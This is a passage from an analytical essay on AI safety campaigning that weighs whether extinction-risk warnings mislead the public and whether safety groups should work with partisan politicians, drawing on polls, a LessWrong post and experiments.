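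Stories about single victims work partly because people feel more for one person than for thousands. This makes a danger seem worse whether it is common or extremely rare. Adding the base rate would make such a story fairer but probably less effective.

Sceptics think that alarming messages are misleading even when every sentence in them is true. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey of AI researchers, argued in Scientific American that merely asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. On this view, repeated warnings make a speculative danger feel probable, and frightened voters then demand bad policies. The Harvard event partly supports this objection. The audience's mean estimate was already far above the 16% average among researchers in 2023, and the event raised it further. The researchers could be wrong, and their question didn't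 ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Still, the study doesn't show that the audience became more accurate.

Staying silent can mislead people too. If researchers with a median estimate of 5% said nothing in public, most people would reasonably conclude that they saw no danger. The sceptics' objection is stronger against one-sided warnings than against warnings in general. Experimenters could address it by testing knowledge as well as worry, for instance by asking participants to guess the range of expert estimates and to state the best argument on each side. A message that raised worry but made those answers worse would fail the test of accuracy.

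### The dispute over partisan allies

Campaigners disagree about whether to work with openly partisan politicians and groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* presents the case for caution, which is that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party turns against it and the cross-party coalition falls apart, as happened with climate change. The reasoning is that most voters rely on cues. If they see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a Republican who supports it appears to be helping the other side, and Republican politicians lose their reason to back it.

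The opposite case appears in a LessWrong post of 30 November 2026 by garrison (2026), *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulating AI companies aggressively is popular.
2. A politician who adopts a popular position looks better for it, and the position looks no worse.
3. Opponents who resist lose support, so they have a reason to give way.
4. Donald Trump is probably the person who matters most for a pause, and he will move only if the issue becomes much more salient.
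5. Partisans have many of the largest audiences, so AI safety groups should welcome them, on the right as well as the left.

The post's examples are weaker than its logic. It says that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism. But he paused most of the new tariffs in April 2025 after stock and bond prices fell sharply, and he retreated in Minneapolis after federal agents killed two people. Criticism may have helped in both cases, but neither shows how much. The tariff example may even count against the argument. Garrison expects Trump to resist anything that would hurt the stock market, so the market pressure that led him to back down on tariffs could also lead him to reject a pause on AI.

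Similarly, Republican attacks on President Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want looser border policy. That is good evidence that a president need not react to attacks by moving the other way, but voters may behave differently. In Gallup's polls, Democrats became much more favourable to immigration during Trump's first term, when restricting it was his signature cause.

The last example is Sanders' opposition to Flock cameras, which read vehicle number plates. Many right-wing social media users responded with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based" (meaning they agreed). Some people can clearly accept a position from a politician they dislike. But those who posted were probably against the cameras already, and Republicans whom Sanders put off had little reason to say so.

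The climate example on the other side also has problems, because climate policy threatened particular industries and regions, and Republicans had reasons to oppose it whoever supported it. There is some direct evidence for alienation, though. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that messages from Democratic politicians were common in climate coverage and that Republican scepticism tended to grow after them.

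Party gaps can also open without safety campaigners causing them. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. It suggests commercialization, Elon Musk and the coming change of government as possible reasons. Similarly, Trump's "hoax" remark explains the party gap of September 2026 at least as well as anything Democrats said, and avoiding partisan allies would not have prevented the gap.

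An ally's goals may also differ from those of an AI safety campaign. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) presents AI as part of an economy that voters already consider rigged. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology think tank, points out that Blue Rose's final slide identifies which rhetoric best "increases support for Democrats". A party that wins votes on an issue benefits when its opponents stay on the unpopular side, but a safety campaign needs those opponents to change sides. Garrison would answer that losing votes is what makes them change.

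Both sides may be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Partisan pressure could push a president toward a popular rule while making his voters like it less. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result also falls between the two positions, since a hostile label reduced the message's effect by about a quarter. If a partisan ally reached twice as many Republicans, and the message had 28% less effect on each of them, the total effect would still be 44% larger (2 × 0.72 = 1.44). This calculation leaves out any lasting damage to the issue's reputation.

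Toscano and Stone tested part of garrison's second step by randomly varying the party and AI policy of a hypothetical congressional candidate. Supporting a policy of making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters, which suggests that a popular AI policy helps the politician who backs it. The experiment didn't measure whether voters support a policy less when a politician from the party they oppose backs it, which is the question in dispute.

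Researchers could test that by describing the same AI safety bill to randomly chosen groups of Republicans as the work of Sanders, Republican senator Josh Hawley, both, or no named sponsor. The cautious side predicts that Sanders' name alone will lower support, while Garrison predicts that it will do little harm to a popular bill. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 70% to 65% would require about 1,300 to 1,400 Republicans in each group.

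An experiment like this covers voters but not politicians under pressure. To study those politicians, researchers could compare Republican legislators whose districts saw heavy partisan campaigning on AI with similar legislators whose districts saw none, and check which later voted for safety rules.
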